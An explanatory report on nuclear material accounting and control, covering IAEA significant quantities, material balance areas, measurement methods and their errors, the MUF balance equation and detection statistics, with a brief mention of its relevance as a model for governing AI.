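# Nuclear material accounting and control: one system for preventing theft and verifying states, and its use as a model for AI

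## Why nuclear sites keep accounts of their material

Nuclear material accounting and control (NMAC) is the system of measurements, records, inventories and handling rules used to track what uranium and plutonium a nuclear site has and where it is. The accounts help the site and its government detect theft, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, check that a government has not taken material from its peaceful programme to make weapons. Specialists call the first purpose nuclear security and the second safeguards. "Accountancy", common in older documents, means the same as "accounting".

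### The materials, and how little is enough

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different masses. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines enriched uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as low-enriched uranium (LEU), which fuels most nuclear power stations, and uranium with 20% or more as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, but it forms in reactors when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays in two steps into plutonium-239. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel.

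Unlike LEU, HEU and plutonium are "direct use" materials, which means a weapon maker can use them without further enrichment or a reactor. The IAEA estimates that a state with its workshops ready and the rest of the bomb already built would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium or HEU metal into finished components, and three to twelve months if it started from LEU.

The IAEA also sets a significant quantity (SQ) for each material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

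| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 (made by irradiating thorium) | 8 kg |
| HEU | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 |
| LEU, natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of contained uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The HEU and LEU figures count only the uranium-235 in the material, so one SQ of uranium enriched to 90% weighs about 28 kg, while one SQ of reactor fuel enriched to 4% weighs nearly 1.9 tonnes. A thief could carry away the 90% uranium in a few trips but would need a lorry for the reactor fuel. Plutonium is even easier to carry, since one SQ is 8 kg, which takes up about 0.4 litres as metal.

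These amounts are small compared with what a large plant handles. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), used fuel from the most common type of power reactor is about 1% plutonium, and a pilot-scale reprocessing plant might take in 80 tonnes of it a year. That much fuel would contain about 800 kg of plutonium, or 100 SQs. Some commercial plants have ten times that capacity, so one SQ would be about a thousandth of the plutonium they process in a year.

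The SQ includes an allowance for the material a weapon maker would lose in processing, so it is not a critical mass, the smallest mass that can keep a chain reaction going. Writers often describe it as the least material that a bomb needs, a description Moore (2025) rejects in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses a figure of 4 kg of plutonium. The IAEA's values date from 1977, when an advisory group of safeguards experts offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

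Cochran argues that the SQ values for plutonium and HEU are about eight times too high, based on estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group. Its estimates for plutonium range from 1 kg, for a highly capable designer seeking a one-kiloton explosion, to 6 kg, for a much less capable one seeking twenty kilotons. Processing losses could explain the gap between the 8 kg SQ and the 6 kg estimate, since someone who wasted a quarter of 8 kg would be left with 6, but they cannot plausibly explain the gap between 8 kg and 1 kg. It therefore seems safer to treat the SQ as a unit for planning inspections than as a threshold below which a loss is harmless. Lowering it would be expensive. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium value would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is chronically short of money.

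### Items, bulk material and two inventories

How a site keeps its accounts depends on whether its staff can count the material or have to measure it. Material in item form comes in individually identifiable units, such as numbered fuel assemblies or sealed drums. Bulk material is loose: liquid, gas, powder, or many small pieces without individual numbers.

A single fuel factory may hold both items and bulk material. Uranium arrives there as a compound, uranium hexafluoride, in numbered cylinders. Workers turn it into oxide powder, press the powder into pellets, seal the pellets into metal rods and bundle the rods into numbered assemblies. Staff can check the numbers on the cylinders and finished assemblies and make sure that nobody has opened or altered them. In between, they must weigh, sample and analyse the material. Pellets are solid objects, but they count as bulk because nobody numbers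 them. Most reactors and fuel stores handle only items. Conversion, enrichment, fuel-making and reprocessing plants handle bulk material, and nearly all the hard accounting problems arise there, because a shortage of 200 grams in a powder line may be only the error of the scales, whereas a missing assembly is obvious.

Every site keeps two figures for the material it holds. The book inventory is the amount that should be present according to the records. It equals the last measured stock plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is the amount staff find by adding up measured or estimated quantities of all the material on hand. Suppose a workshop measured 100 kg of plutonium in January, and by June had received 40 kg and shipped 30 kg. Its book inventory is 110 kg. If the June stocktaking finds 109.8 kg, the 0.2 kg difference is material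 unaccounted for (MUF), which may or may not mean that someone took it. This calculation works only for an area with fixed boundaries, where staff can measure whatever enters, leaves or stays. Such an area is called a material balance area (MBA), and a large plant may have several.

### Theft, diversion and the three parties

Theft is the removal of nuclear material by a person or group against the will of the operator, the organisation that runs the site. For example, a technician might pocket a few grams of powder each week. Diversion is removal by the state, and the operator may be helping. A government might order the plant to send several kilograms to a secret workshop and record them as waste. Both theft and diversion can be abrupt, with the whole quantity taken at once, or protracted, with small amounts taken many times.

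The IAEA's definition of diversion includes removal "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to prove that missing material went into a bomb. States report theft in the international accounts under "other loss", the same heading that covers irretrievable accidental losses.

The operator, the national authority and the IAEA all rely on the accounts. The operator needs them to run its process and keep its licence. It also has final responsibility for protecting the material, so it wants to know quickly if an employee is stealing. The national authority licenses and inspects the operator and sends reports on its material to the IAEA. (In the European Union, the European Commission does much of this work on behalf of the European Atomic Energy Community.) The authority wants to catch thieves and careless operators, and to show other countries that the state is keeping its promises. Its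 position is awkward because it supervises the operator but belongs to the state that the IAEA checks.

The IAEA's interest is narrower. In *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1985), the agency described itself as an international auditor and compared its attitude to that of airport security, where screeners assume that any bag might hold a forbidden object without suspecting a particular passenger. The IAEA likewise assumes that diversion is possible in every country, and it checks the accounts with that possibility in mind.

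All three parties compare the material unaccounted for (MUF) with the discrepancy that measurement error alone would produce. The operator and the authority do this to check whether they have recorded every flow and stock correctly. The IAEA also checks whether legitimate error explains the MUF well enough to rule out diversion.

The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In most of them, the agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use. In India, Israel and Pakistan, it covers only specified items. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), it covers only facilities that the IAEA picks from a list the state has offered. At many sites in those eight countries, only the operator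 and the government use the accounts.

### Accounting, control and physical protection

Accounting establishes what material is present, how much, and where. Control governs who may handle or move it. Typical measures are a rule that two people must be present whenever anyone opens a vault, seals that show tampering, and written authorisation for each transfer. Physical protection consists of the fences, guards and alarms that keep intruders out and delay anyone trying to leave with stolen material.

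*Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System* (West, 2018), a training course from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, illustrates the difference with a site that has the best guards and the toughest fences in the world. When the workers leave through the checkpoint at the end of a shift, the guards may have no way of knowing whether anyone stole nuclear material, because everyone who left had a right to be there. Only the accounts and the controls on handling can show whether a theft took place. In a second example, an armed gang attacks the site. The alarms and the guards will probably reveal that a theft took place, but only the accounting records can establish which material is gone and whether the police have later recovered all of it.

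The IAEA's 2015 guide *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* recommends keeping accounting and physical protection separate, since a thief may work in either department. Accounting staff should not have access to the alarm systems, or protection staff to the accounting records, without the other department's permission. An employee who could both alter the ledger and switch off an alarm would have most of what a theft requires. The separation is not complete, because guards have to know roughly where the material is to protect it, and both departments may use the same cameras.

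### The legal bases

Most states have to keep accounts because of their safeguards agreements with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. It makes accounting the measure "of fundamental importance" and treats cameras and seals as complements. It also requires the state to run a national accounting system, which the IAEA verifies through independent measurements and observations. According to an IAEA article on these national systems, the committee that drafted the model in 1970 wanted an organisation in each state to do as much of the groundwork for international safeguards as it could.

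Paragraph 32 of the model requires the national system to rest on material balance areas and to provide, as appropriate, for eight things:

- a measurement system for material received, produced, shipped, lost and in stock
- an evaluation of how precise and accurate the measurements are
- procedures for reviewing cases in which the sender and the receiver of a shipment measure it differently
- procedures for taking a physical inventory
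- procedures for evaluating stocks and losses that nobody has measured
- records and reports that show the stock in each area and every change to it
- checks that staff are applying the accounting procedures correctly
- procedures for reporting to the IAEA

Every item in paragraph 32 except the last would be useful to a government that worried only about thieves, but none concerns who may enter a vault or open a container. In safeguards documents, "control" refers mainly to the state's control over its operators through laws, licences, inspections and audits. In security guidance, it also covers the handling of material inside the plant. A state could therefore meet every item in paragraph 32 and still have weak control over how material is handled.

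The security obligation came later and from a different source, the UN Security Council. *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups, binds every UN member, including those outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It requires them to "account for and secure" the relevant materials in production, use, storage and transport, and lists physical protection as a separate duty. The measures need only be appropriate and effective, which leaves each government much room to decide what is enough.

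The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), known as INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, recommends that an operator control all the nuclear material at its facility, and be able to account for it, at all times. This is demanding because a site takes a full physical inventory only periodically. Between inventories, the operator has to rely on its books and on its control of the material. The recommendations do not bind states by themselves, but some bilateral supply agreements have made earlier versions compulsory for the material they cover, as *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains.

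The IAEA's 2015 guide made the security use of the accounts explicit. It explains how an operator can use its accounting and control system to guard against insiders, people with authorised access who might steal nuclear material, and warns that the system may need strengthening first. The guide is voluntary and does not change safeguards obligations.

AI researchers have looked to this system because advanced AI raises similar worries that someone will steal a powerful model or that a state will secretly break an agreement limiting AI. Another reason is that AI also depends on things one might count, such as chips and computation.

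## How nuclear material is measured, recorded and inventoried

Suppose a factory that makes mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide for power reactors, receives four sealed cans of plutonium oxide powder. Together the cans hold about 9.1 kg of powder, of which 8 kg is plutonium, or one significant quantity. Workers will turn the powder into fuel rods. By the time the rods leave, some of the plutonium will be in scrap, in waste drums and stuck inside the machinery, and the accounts have to cover all of it.

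### Balance areas and measurement points

The operator divides the factory into MBAs so it can tell where a discrepancy arose. The IAEA's design guide for fuel fabrication plants describes a layout with three: a store for incoming material, the process line, and a store for finished fuel. The two stores handle only items, so all the bulk material is on the process line. If the four cans turn out to hold less plutonium than the shipper stated, the difference appears in the accounts of the incoming store, separately from any powder lost on the process line.

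Key measurement points (KMPs) are the places where staff can measure material as it moves or while it is in stock. The three-area layout has six. At four of these, staff measure material when it arrives, when it crosses each of the two internal boundaries, and when it leaves. The fifth is for receipts and shipments of high-grade material, if the plant has any, and the sixth is for solid waste and laboratory samples, which also contain uranium or plutonium. A plant can instead run as a single MBA if it has enough KMPs to separate disagreements with shippers from its own losses.

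West points out that areas drawn for security are typically smaller than those drawn for safeguards. If 50 g of plutonium is missing from an area with one workshop and six employees, the operator knows where to look and whom to ask. But every extra boundary adds another place where someone has to measure and sign.

A power reactor needs much less measurement because it handles only discrete items, and staff mostly read identification numbers and check positions. The uranium and plutonium in the fuel change as the reactor runs, but the operator calculates those changes and enters them in the books. The material unaccounted for (MUF) should therefore be zero, and any other figure means that staff have mislaid an item, someone has stolen one, or the records are wrong. At a fabrication plant, the MUF would be exactly zero only by coincidence, because measurements of bulk material contain errors.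 A reprocessing plant has a further difficulty because the plutonium content of the used fuel it receives has only been calculated. Staff first measure it after dissolving the fuel in acid, using the volume of the intensely radioactive solution and a sample of a few millilitres.

### Measurement methods and their errors

Plutonium oxide powder weighs more than the plutonium in it because it also contains oxygen and impurities, and it can absorb moisture from the air. Staff therefore multiply the powder's weight by the fraction that is plutonium, which a laboratory measures from a sample. For a solution, they multiply the volume by the plutonium concentration. They calculate the volume in a tank from the liquid's pressure, density and temperature, using an earlier calibration with known amounts of liquid.

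Sampling adds its own error, because a gram or two has to represent the whole container. The error is small for a well-mixed powder and large for a drum of sweepings.

In destructive analysis, the laboratory uses up the sample. In gravimetry, the analyst converts the plutonium to a pure compound and weighs it. In titration, the analyst adds a reagent until it has reacted with all the plutonium, and calculates the amount of plutonium from the amount of reagent. In isotope dilution mass spectrometry, the analyst mixes in a known quantity of an isotope that is scarce in the sample and measures how far the isotope proportions shift.

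Non-destructive assay measures nuclear material without opening its container. Each isotope emits gamma rays at particular energies, so gamma spectrometry can show the proportions of the isotopes. Dense material and thick steel absorb gamma rays, which limits the method for large or heavily packed items. Neutrons penetrate better. Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at once, and a neutron counter picks out neutrons that arrive almost together. Staff calculate total plutonium from that count and the isotopic proportions, which usually come from a gamma measurement. Uranium usually emits too few neutrons to measure this way, so staff fire neutrons into it and count the resulting fissions.

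Calorimetry measures the heat plutonium gives off through radioactive decay. This heat escapes whatever the packaging or chemical form, so the method suits mixed material that other instruments measure poorly. Measuring one can often takes hours. The heat per gram depends on the isotopes, so the method also needs a gamma measurement to determine their proportions.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the measurement errors that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The values come mainly from more than 30 years of results in which an operator and an inspector measured the same material. Outside specialists then reviewed the values, which are goals and have no legal force. Some of the values for non-destructive measurements are provisional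 because they are based on expert judgement or small data sets.

The list divides each error into a random part and a systematic part. A random error varies from one measurement to the next, so a reading that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. A systematic error pushes every reading the same way, as a badly calibrated scale does. If staff weigh a hundred 10 kg containers on a scale with a random error of 2 g and a systematic error of 2 g, the random errors add up to only about 20 g, while the systematic errors add up to 200 g. When specialists revised the target values in 2010, some objected to the split because laboratories normally report a single uncertainty. Those who evaluate whole-plant balances replied that they needed the split to add up many results correctly. The published tables now give both parts and a combined figure.

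| Measurement | Random error (%) | Systematic error (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing up to 20 kg on an electronic balance | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volume in a main accounting tank, new large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Volume in a main accounting tank, older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Sampling plutonium oxide powder | 0.1 | not set | – |
| Sampling dirty MOX scrap | 10 | not set | – |
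| Plutonium oxide by gravimetry | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plutonium oxide by titration | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Plutonium by isotope dilution, in a glovebox | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Can of plutonium oxide by neutron counting | 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Dirty MOX scrap by neutron counting | 5 | 1 | 5.1 |
| Drum of plutonium waste by neutron counting | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |

Each figure is one standard deviation, as a percentage of the amount measured, so about two-thirds of results should fall within that margin of the true value. The isotope dilution figures are for the most careful of the listed procedures. Nuclear Engineering International gives a rule of thumb that destructive analysis has uncertainties of 0.1% to 1% and non-destructive assay 1% to 10%. The table fits this rule, except that waste drums fall just outside it.

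Gamma results depend heavily on the equipment. For oxide that is more than 80% plutonium-239, the random error in the plutonium-240 share is 1.5% with a suitable germanium detector looking through thin steel, and about 16% with the portable type. The 2022 edition gives a target for the heat per gram that staff derive from the gamma spectrum, but none for calorimetry itself. The target random error is 0.6% to 1% for pure plutonium oxide in good conditions, and a calorimetry result that relies on the heat-per-gram figure cannot be more precise than that.

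### The batch from receipt to shipment

The IAEA's 2015 guide describes what should happen to the four cans at each step, though plants differ in the details. Before dispatch, the shipper measures the powder and seals the cans. Staff who can recognise nuclear material watch the packing, and it is good practice for two people to check the data and the seals. At the factory, the receiving staff inspect the transport container, count the cans, read their numbers and examine their seals. The people who move the cans and those who verify the move both sign the record. If everything matches the shipping papers, the accounting staff enter the cans in the books immediately, using the shipper's figure of 8,000 g of plutonium.

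The factory then keeps the cans apart from other stock until it has made its own measurement. Suppose staff weigh the powder, analyse one sample by titration and get a result of 7,985 g. The target errors for weighing, sampling and titration combine to about 0.24%, or 19 g. If the shipper's figure is equally good and the two sites' errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 27 g. A gap of 15 g is therefore unremarkable, but one of 70 g would arise by chance in fewer than one shipment in a hundred.

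The operator sets the largest acceptable shipper-receiver difference in advance and reports anything larger to the shipper and the national authority. West lists steps that might follow: isolating the shipment, checking the instruments and recalibrating them if necessary, measuring again, and interviewing staff at both sites and the transport crew. A different organisation may do the new measurement, to avoid a conflict of interest. Nobody should process the powder until the difference is resolved, since blending would destroy the evidence. The operator should also add up the differences over many shipments. If every shipment measured 20 g short, none would exceed a limit of 50 g, but the total shortfall after ten shipments would be 200 g.

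For sealed rods and assemblies, the receiver may accept the shipper's figure if the casing is intact, so a reactor operator does not have to measure fuel it cannot open.

The cans now go into a vault. Staff record each can's number, seal number and exact shelf. Whenever someone moves a can, staff add a new signed entry with the old and new locations. They do not need to measure the powder again as long as the seal is intact and they can show that nobody has tampered with it. This unbroken assurance is called continuity of knowledge.

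An authorised manager approves the withdrawal of powder for production. Staff weigh the cans as they cross into the process area, and the people who move and verify them sign the transfer record. Workers open the cans inside gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, and blend the powder with uranium oxide. The four cans are then no longer separate items. Their plutonium is part of a new batch with its own number, and the records have to show which cans went into it. Safety rules limit how much plutonium can be in one place, because too much together could start a chain reaction. A MOX plant therefore works in small portions and has more containers to track than a uranium plant of similar size.

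Workers weigh the blend and send samples to the laboratory. The sample form records who took the sample, the container it came from and the instrument used, and those who perform or review the analysis sign the form. Samples have to stay in the accounts because a few grams at a time can add up.

Suppose 7,600 g of the plutonium ends up in fuel rods, 300 g in scrap and 60 g in waste, while 40 g stays in the equipment. The scrap is grinding dust and rejected pellets that the plant intends to recycle. If it is full of impurities, neutron counting has an error of about 5%, or 15 g, which is nearly as much as the 19 g error on the entire 8 kg at receipt. Staff can reduce the problem by recycling scrap often, keeping it separate for each machine and shift, and measuring it promptly. The waste drums have a larger percentage error, but they hold only 60 g, so it amounts to about 7 g. Once staff have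 measured a drum, they move its plutonium to a waste account or record it as a discard.

The 40 g in the equipment is hold-up, which is hard to measure. Good design reduces it, for example by using smooth surfaces and by placing filters close to the glovebox, where staff can take them out and measure them.

Finally, workers seal the pellets in rods and the rods in a numbered assembly, and the material is again accounted for as an item. The plutonium content on its label comes from the pellet weights and laboratory results. A neutron counter can check a complete assembly without opening it, but the combined target error is about 3%, so the check can confirm the label but not make it more accurate. For the shipment, staff record the assembly number, the measured content and its uncertainty, and the seals on the transport container. They also check that containers leaving as "empty" are empty.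 Management authorises the move, and the people who carry it out and verify it sign for it.

### Records and corrections

By this time the batch has produced dozens of documents. Source documents are the originals made when something happened, such as a shipping paper, a weighing ticket or a laboratory report. Operating records describe how the plant ran and include blending data, tank readings and the calibration history of a scale. Accounting records are the ledger, which shows what material is where, how much there is and what has changed. The IAEA guide recommends that every ledger entry carry a reference number leading back to the source document, the operating record or both. Anyone who doubts the figure of 7,985 g can then find the laboratory report and check which balance was used and when it was last calibrated.

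A ledger entry for one can should give at least:

- its number, history, MBA and location
- the type and chemical form of the material, and the kind of container
- the gross, empty and net weights, the plutonium content and the isotopic composition
- the measurement methods and their uncertainties
- the type of transaction, the date it took place and the date someone recorded it
- the seal number and the signatures, on paper or electronic

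The two dates make it possible to spot late entries, which may result from carelessness or an attempt to cover something up. Using records like these, the system should be able to print a list of everything in an MBA at any time.

Changes to the records are normal, as when the factory replaced the shipper's figure of 8,000 g with its own figure of 7,985 g. The guide requires every change to be logged in a form that nobody can alter. The old figure, the new one and the laboratory report that justified the change all remain available. If a clerk typed 2,013 g instead of the 2,031 g on the weighing ticket, the mistake would also remain visible after it was corrected. An employee who lowered a figure to hide a theft would therefore leave a record of the change.

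This works only if the log and the source documents are out of the employee's reach. Users should be able to enter only the transactions their jobs require, and only in their assigned MBAs. A second person or a computer should confirm each new entry. Scales and barcode readers that send data directly to the system reduce typing errors and give people fewer chances to invent a number. The guide also warns that the system's administrator could be the thief, so the site needs a way to rebuild the records if someone with full access alters or destroys them. A small site with few items can do all this on paper.

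### Taking a physical inventory

The operator checks the book inventory by taking a physical inventory at intervals that depend on the type and quantity of the material. The state sets the minimum frequency.

To take an inventory, staff first halt all movements of material and fix a cut-off time, so that they count each container once and no delivery falls between two accounting periods. In a bulk plant, they usually shut down the process and clean out the equipment as far as they can. They put loose powder and scrap into containers and try to measure the hold-up, which is the material still inside the equipment. Some plants have to take the inventory while the process is running, so staff have to estimate how much material the equipment contains. A shutdown also lets staff recalibrate instruments that are inaccessible during production.

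Next, the accounting staff list the material recorded in each MBA. The people who count the material should not be responsible for it, and none should work alone. They check each item's number, location and seal, and may attach a coloured sticker to mark it as counted. They also open or measure supposedly empty containers and account for other substances that someone could have put in place of uranium or plutonium.

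Staff then establish the quantity of material in each item, either by measuring it or by using an earlier measurement that an intact seal has protected since. In a store of several hundred sealed cans, they can check the seals and perhaps put a few cans in a neutron counter instead of remeasuring every can. This confirmatory measurement is too coarse to replace the original figure, but it would reveal a can whose contents had been replaced with sand. If a seal is broken or has the wrong number, staff can no longer rely on the earlier figure. For unsealed bulk material, staff check that the instruments are calibrated, then mix, sample, weigh and analyse the material as they did at receipt.

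The accounting staff compare the two lists item by item. Some differences have simple explanations, such as a can on the wrong shelf or a transfer that nobody entered. The staff correct these and calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF) for the period. If the MUF is larger than measurement error can explain, the operator investigates.

The operator can also take an inventory without notice, for instance after an alarm or a credible claim that material is missing. If the only sign of trouble is a broken lock in one room, the operator may limit the count to that room. The count should start with the material a thief would want most.

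At the end of a routine inventory, the staff adjust the books to match the measured stock, which becomes the opening figure for the next period. A shortage of 100 g therefore no longer shows in the running balance, only in the record of past figures for material unaccounted for (MUF). The operator has to keep these figures and add them up, because someone who takes a little in every period may never cause a suspicious MUF in any single period.

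## The material balance and its margin of error

To judge whether a shortage in a plutonium plant's accounts could be a theft, the operator has to know how large a discrepancy measurement error alone usually causes. This discrepancy may be well under one significant quantity (SQ) at a small plant, but it can be ten SQs at the largest plants. Experts have argued since at least 1990 about whether accounting can protect plants that large.

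### The balance equation

The material unaccounted for (MUF) in a period is

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period and PE is the physical inventory at the end. X is everything that came in, and Y is everything that went out, including measured waste and known losses such as radioactive decay. The part in brackets is the book inventory.

At a site that handles only items, the MUF should be zero even if some labels are slightly wrong. A fuel assembly enters and leaves the accounts at the value on its label, so any error in the label cancels. For bulk material, measurement errors need not cancel. A reprocessing plant, for example, uses different instruments to measure plutonium as a solution when it arrives and as a powder when it leaves.

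The MUF is negative when staff find more material than the books show. This can happen because of measurement error, which can make a result too high as easily as too low, or because workers recover hold-up from an earlier period. If 10 kg collects in the filters one year and workers recover it the next, the MUF is 10 kg too high in the first year and 10 kg too low in the second. A negative MUF does not prove that nothing is missing. If someone takes 5 kg in a year when errors inflate the closing inventory by 8 kg, the MUF is −3 kg.

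If measurement error were the only cause, positive and negative values would average out to about zero over many periods. Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972) summarised an analysis of more than 200 past values from reprocessing and other plants in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*. But the average was always slightly above zero, which they attributed to material that left unmeasured or stayed hidden in the equipment. Systematic measurement error was still the largest contributor, and in one data set it alone could explain 80% of the values.

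### How measurement errors add up

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that the MUF would have if measurement error were its only cause. Calculating it requires a model of the errors. In the model commonly used at the IAEA, a measured value equals the true value multiplied by (1 + random error + systematic error). The systematic error stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) describes this model. MAPIT is a free program from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States for testing how well a plant's accounts would reveal a loss.

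Suppose a plant measures n batches, each containing a mass m. Call the random error of the first batch e₁, that of the second e₂, and so on, and call the shared systematic error b. The total error is then

m(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) + n m b

The random errors are independent, so their variances add. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation.) If each has a standard deviation of r, the random part contributes n m² r². The systematic error multiplies the whole mass n m at once, so if its standard deviation is s, it contributes (n m)² s². This gives

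variance of MUF = n m² r² + (n m)² s²

The random part of sigma-MUF therefore grows only with the square root of the number of batches, while the systematic part grows in proportion to the number of batches.

Suppose a plant measures 400 batches of 20 kg of plutonium in a year, with random and systematic errors of 1% each. The total is 8,000 kg, about what a large commercial reprocessing plant handles. The random part is √400 × 20 kg × 0.01, or 4 kg. The systematic part is 8,000 kg × 0.01, or 80 kg. Combined, they give a sigma-MUF of 80.1 kg. Eliminating the random error would lower this by only 0.1 kg.

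The example counts only the error in measuring the input. If the plant measures its output with an independent systematic error of the same size, sigma-MUF rises to about 113 kg. The opening and closing inventories add their own errors, but these can partly cancel. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* shows that an instrument reading 1% high overstates both inventories, and only the difference between them enters the balance. If the two inventories are equal, the shared error cancels.

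The example also assumes that one calibration lasts all year. If the plant recalibrated every month and each calibration had an independent error, the systematic part would fall from 80 kg to about 23 kg. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a laboratory that calibrates against the same imperfect reference material repeats part of the error each time.

The sizes of the errors are also uncertain. Specialists can predict them from the physics of an instrument or estimate them from repeated measurements of the same material, and the predictions are often too low. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017) calls the error that the predictions miss "dark uncertainty". *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) gives an example from gamma measurements of uranium enrichment. Predicted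 random errors ranged from under 0.5% to about 1%, whereas comparisons of real measurements on drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4% for the uranium-235 content. An operator that relied on the predictions would set its alarm threshold too low and investigate too many innocent discrepancies.

### False alarms and missed losses

A balance combines many measurements, so its error roughly follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). An operator that accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing is missing can therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.645 times sigma-MUF, or about 132 kg for the plant above.

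A real loss shifts the whole curve upwards by the amount lost. If exactly 132 kg is missing, the MUF is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the chance of an alarm is 50%. To raise the chance to 95%, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 times sigma-MUF. The total is 3.29 times sigma-MUF, which for this plant is about 263 kg, or 33 SQs. In general,

chance of an alarm = Φ(L ÷ sigma-MUF − 1.645)

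where L is the loss and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. For the example plant the results are as follows.

| Plutonium missing over the year | SQs | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 40 kg | 5 | 13% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

The loss of one SQ thus barely changes the chance of an alarm.

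The alarm threshold is a choice, and a higher one reduces false alarms but makes losses harder to detect. According to Burr and colleagues, systems typically give an alarm when the MUF exceeds two to three times sigma-MUF. At three times, a false alarm would occur in about one balance in 700, but a loss from the example plant would have to reach about 370 kg for a 95% chance of detection. A moderately strict threshold raises the detectable loss by less. In an example by Avenhaus and colleagues, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raised the detectable loss from 2% to 2.5% of the plant's input.

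The IAEA's advisory group recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ, with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Bonner and colleagues point out that a 95% chance of detection requires sigma-MUF to be no more than one SQ divided by 3.3. For plutonium, that limit is 2.4 kg. If the overall error is 1% of the material handled, a plant can process about 240 kg between inventories before it exceeds the limit. The example plant would process that much in eleven days.

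Smaller plants come closer to the limit. Bonner and colleagues consider one that processes 100 SQs (800 kg) of plutonium a year with an overall error of 0.5%. Its sigma-MUF is half an SQ, which is still above the limit, and the chance of detecting the loss of one SQ is about 64%.

### Miller's argument about large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group, that the IAEA could not rely on accounting to meet its own detection goals at large plants that handle plutonium in bulk. For separated plutonium, the goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg, or one significant quantity (SQ), within a month. The errors in such a plant's accounts were typically about 1% of the plutonium it processed in a year, or ten SQs.

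Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, retraced Miller's calculation for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. The IAEA's formula for the smallest loss it could expect to detect by accounting was 3.29 × the relative measurement error × the plutonium handled between inventories. With a 1% error and one inventory a year, Miller got 246 kg, more than 30 SQs. This is slightly lower than the 263 kg above because it implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

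A loss of 246 kg would have a 95% chance of setting off an alarm, so the argument depends on smaller losses. If the annual balance were the example plant's only safeguard, someone who took five SQs in a year would have an 87% chance of setting off no alarm. Cochran put inventory differences at reprocessing plants at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. From this, he similarly estimated that a state with a large plant could divert one SQ in about a month without detection.

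The IAEA accepted the technical point. It had adopted a looser target, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what measurements at each plant could realistically detect. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes this as lowering the standard until existing safeguards could meet it. The IAEA's 1991 criteria did not include the target. Some observers saw the omission as a move towards stricter standards, but Lyman suggested that it could also be a way to hide how poorly conventional accounting performed. He had seen no report claiming that the safeguards at Rokkasho, then the most advanced in the world, would meet the original goals.

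Cochran notes that the IAEA accepted those goals as guidelines, not requirements, but Miller still thought they were reasonable criteria for judging safeguards. He wanted the international system to be credible, and he expected strict goals to push national systems towards accounts good enough to deter insiders. Lyman adds that a few kilograms of plutonium may matter less to a state that can build a secret plant than to a terrorist group that wants one or two bombs. This seems right, and it means the weakness is at least as serious for nuclear security as for safeguards.

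Lyman also argued that the IAEA should accept more false alarms. He wrote that after the attacks of September 2001, people put up with sensitive screening at airports because they understood the stakes. Nine years later, Kuperman and colleagues, including Lyman, wrote that false alarms interrupt production and that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch them off.

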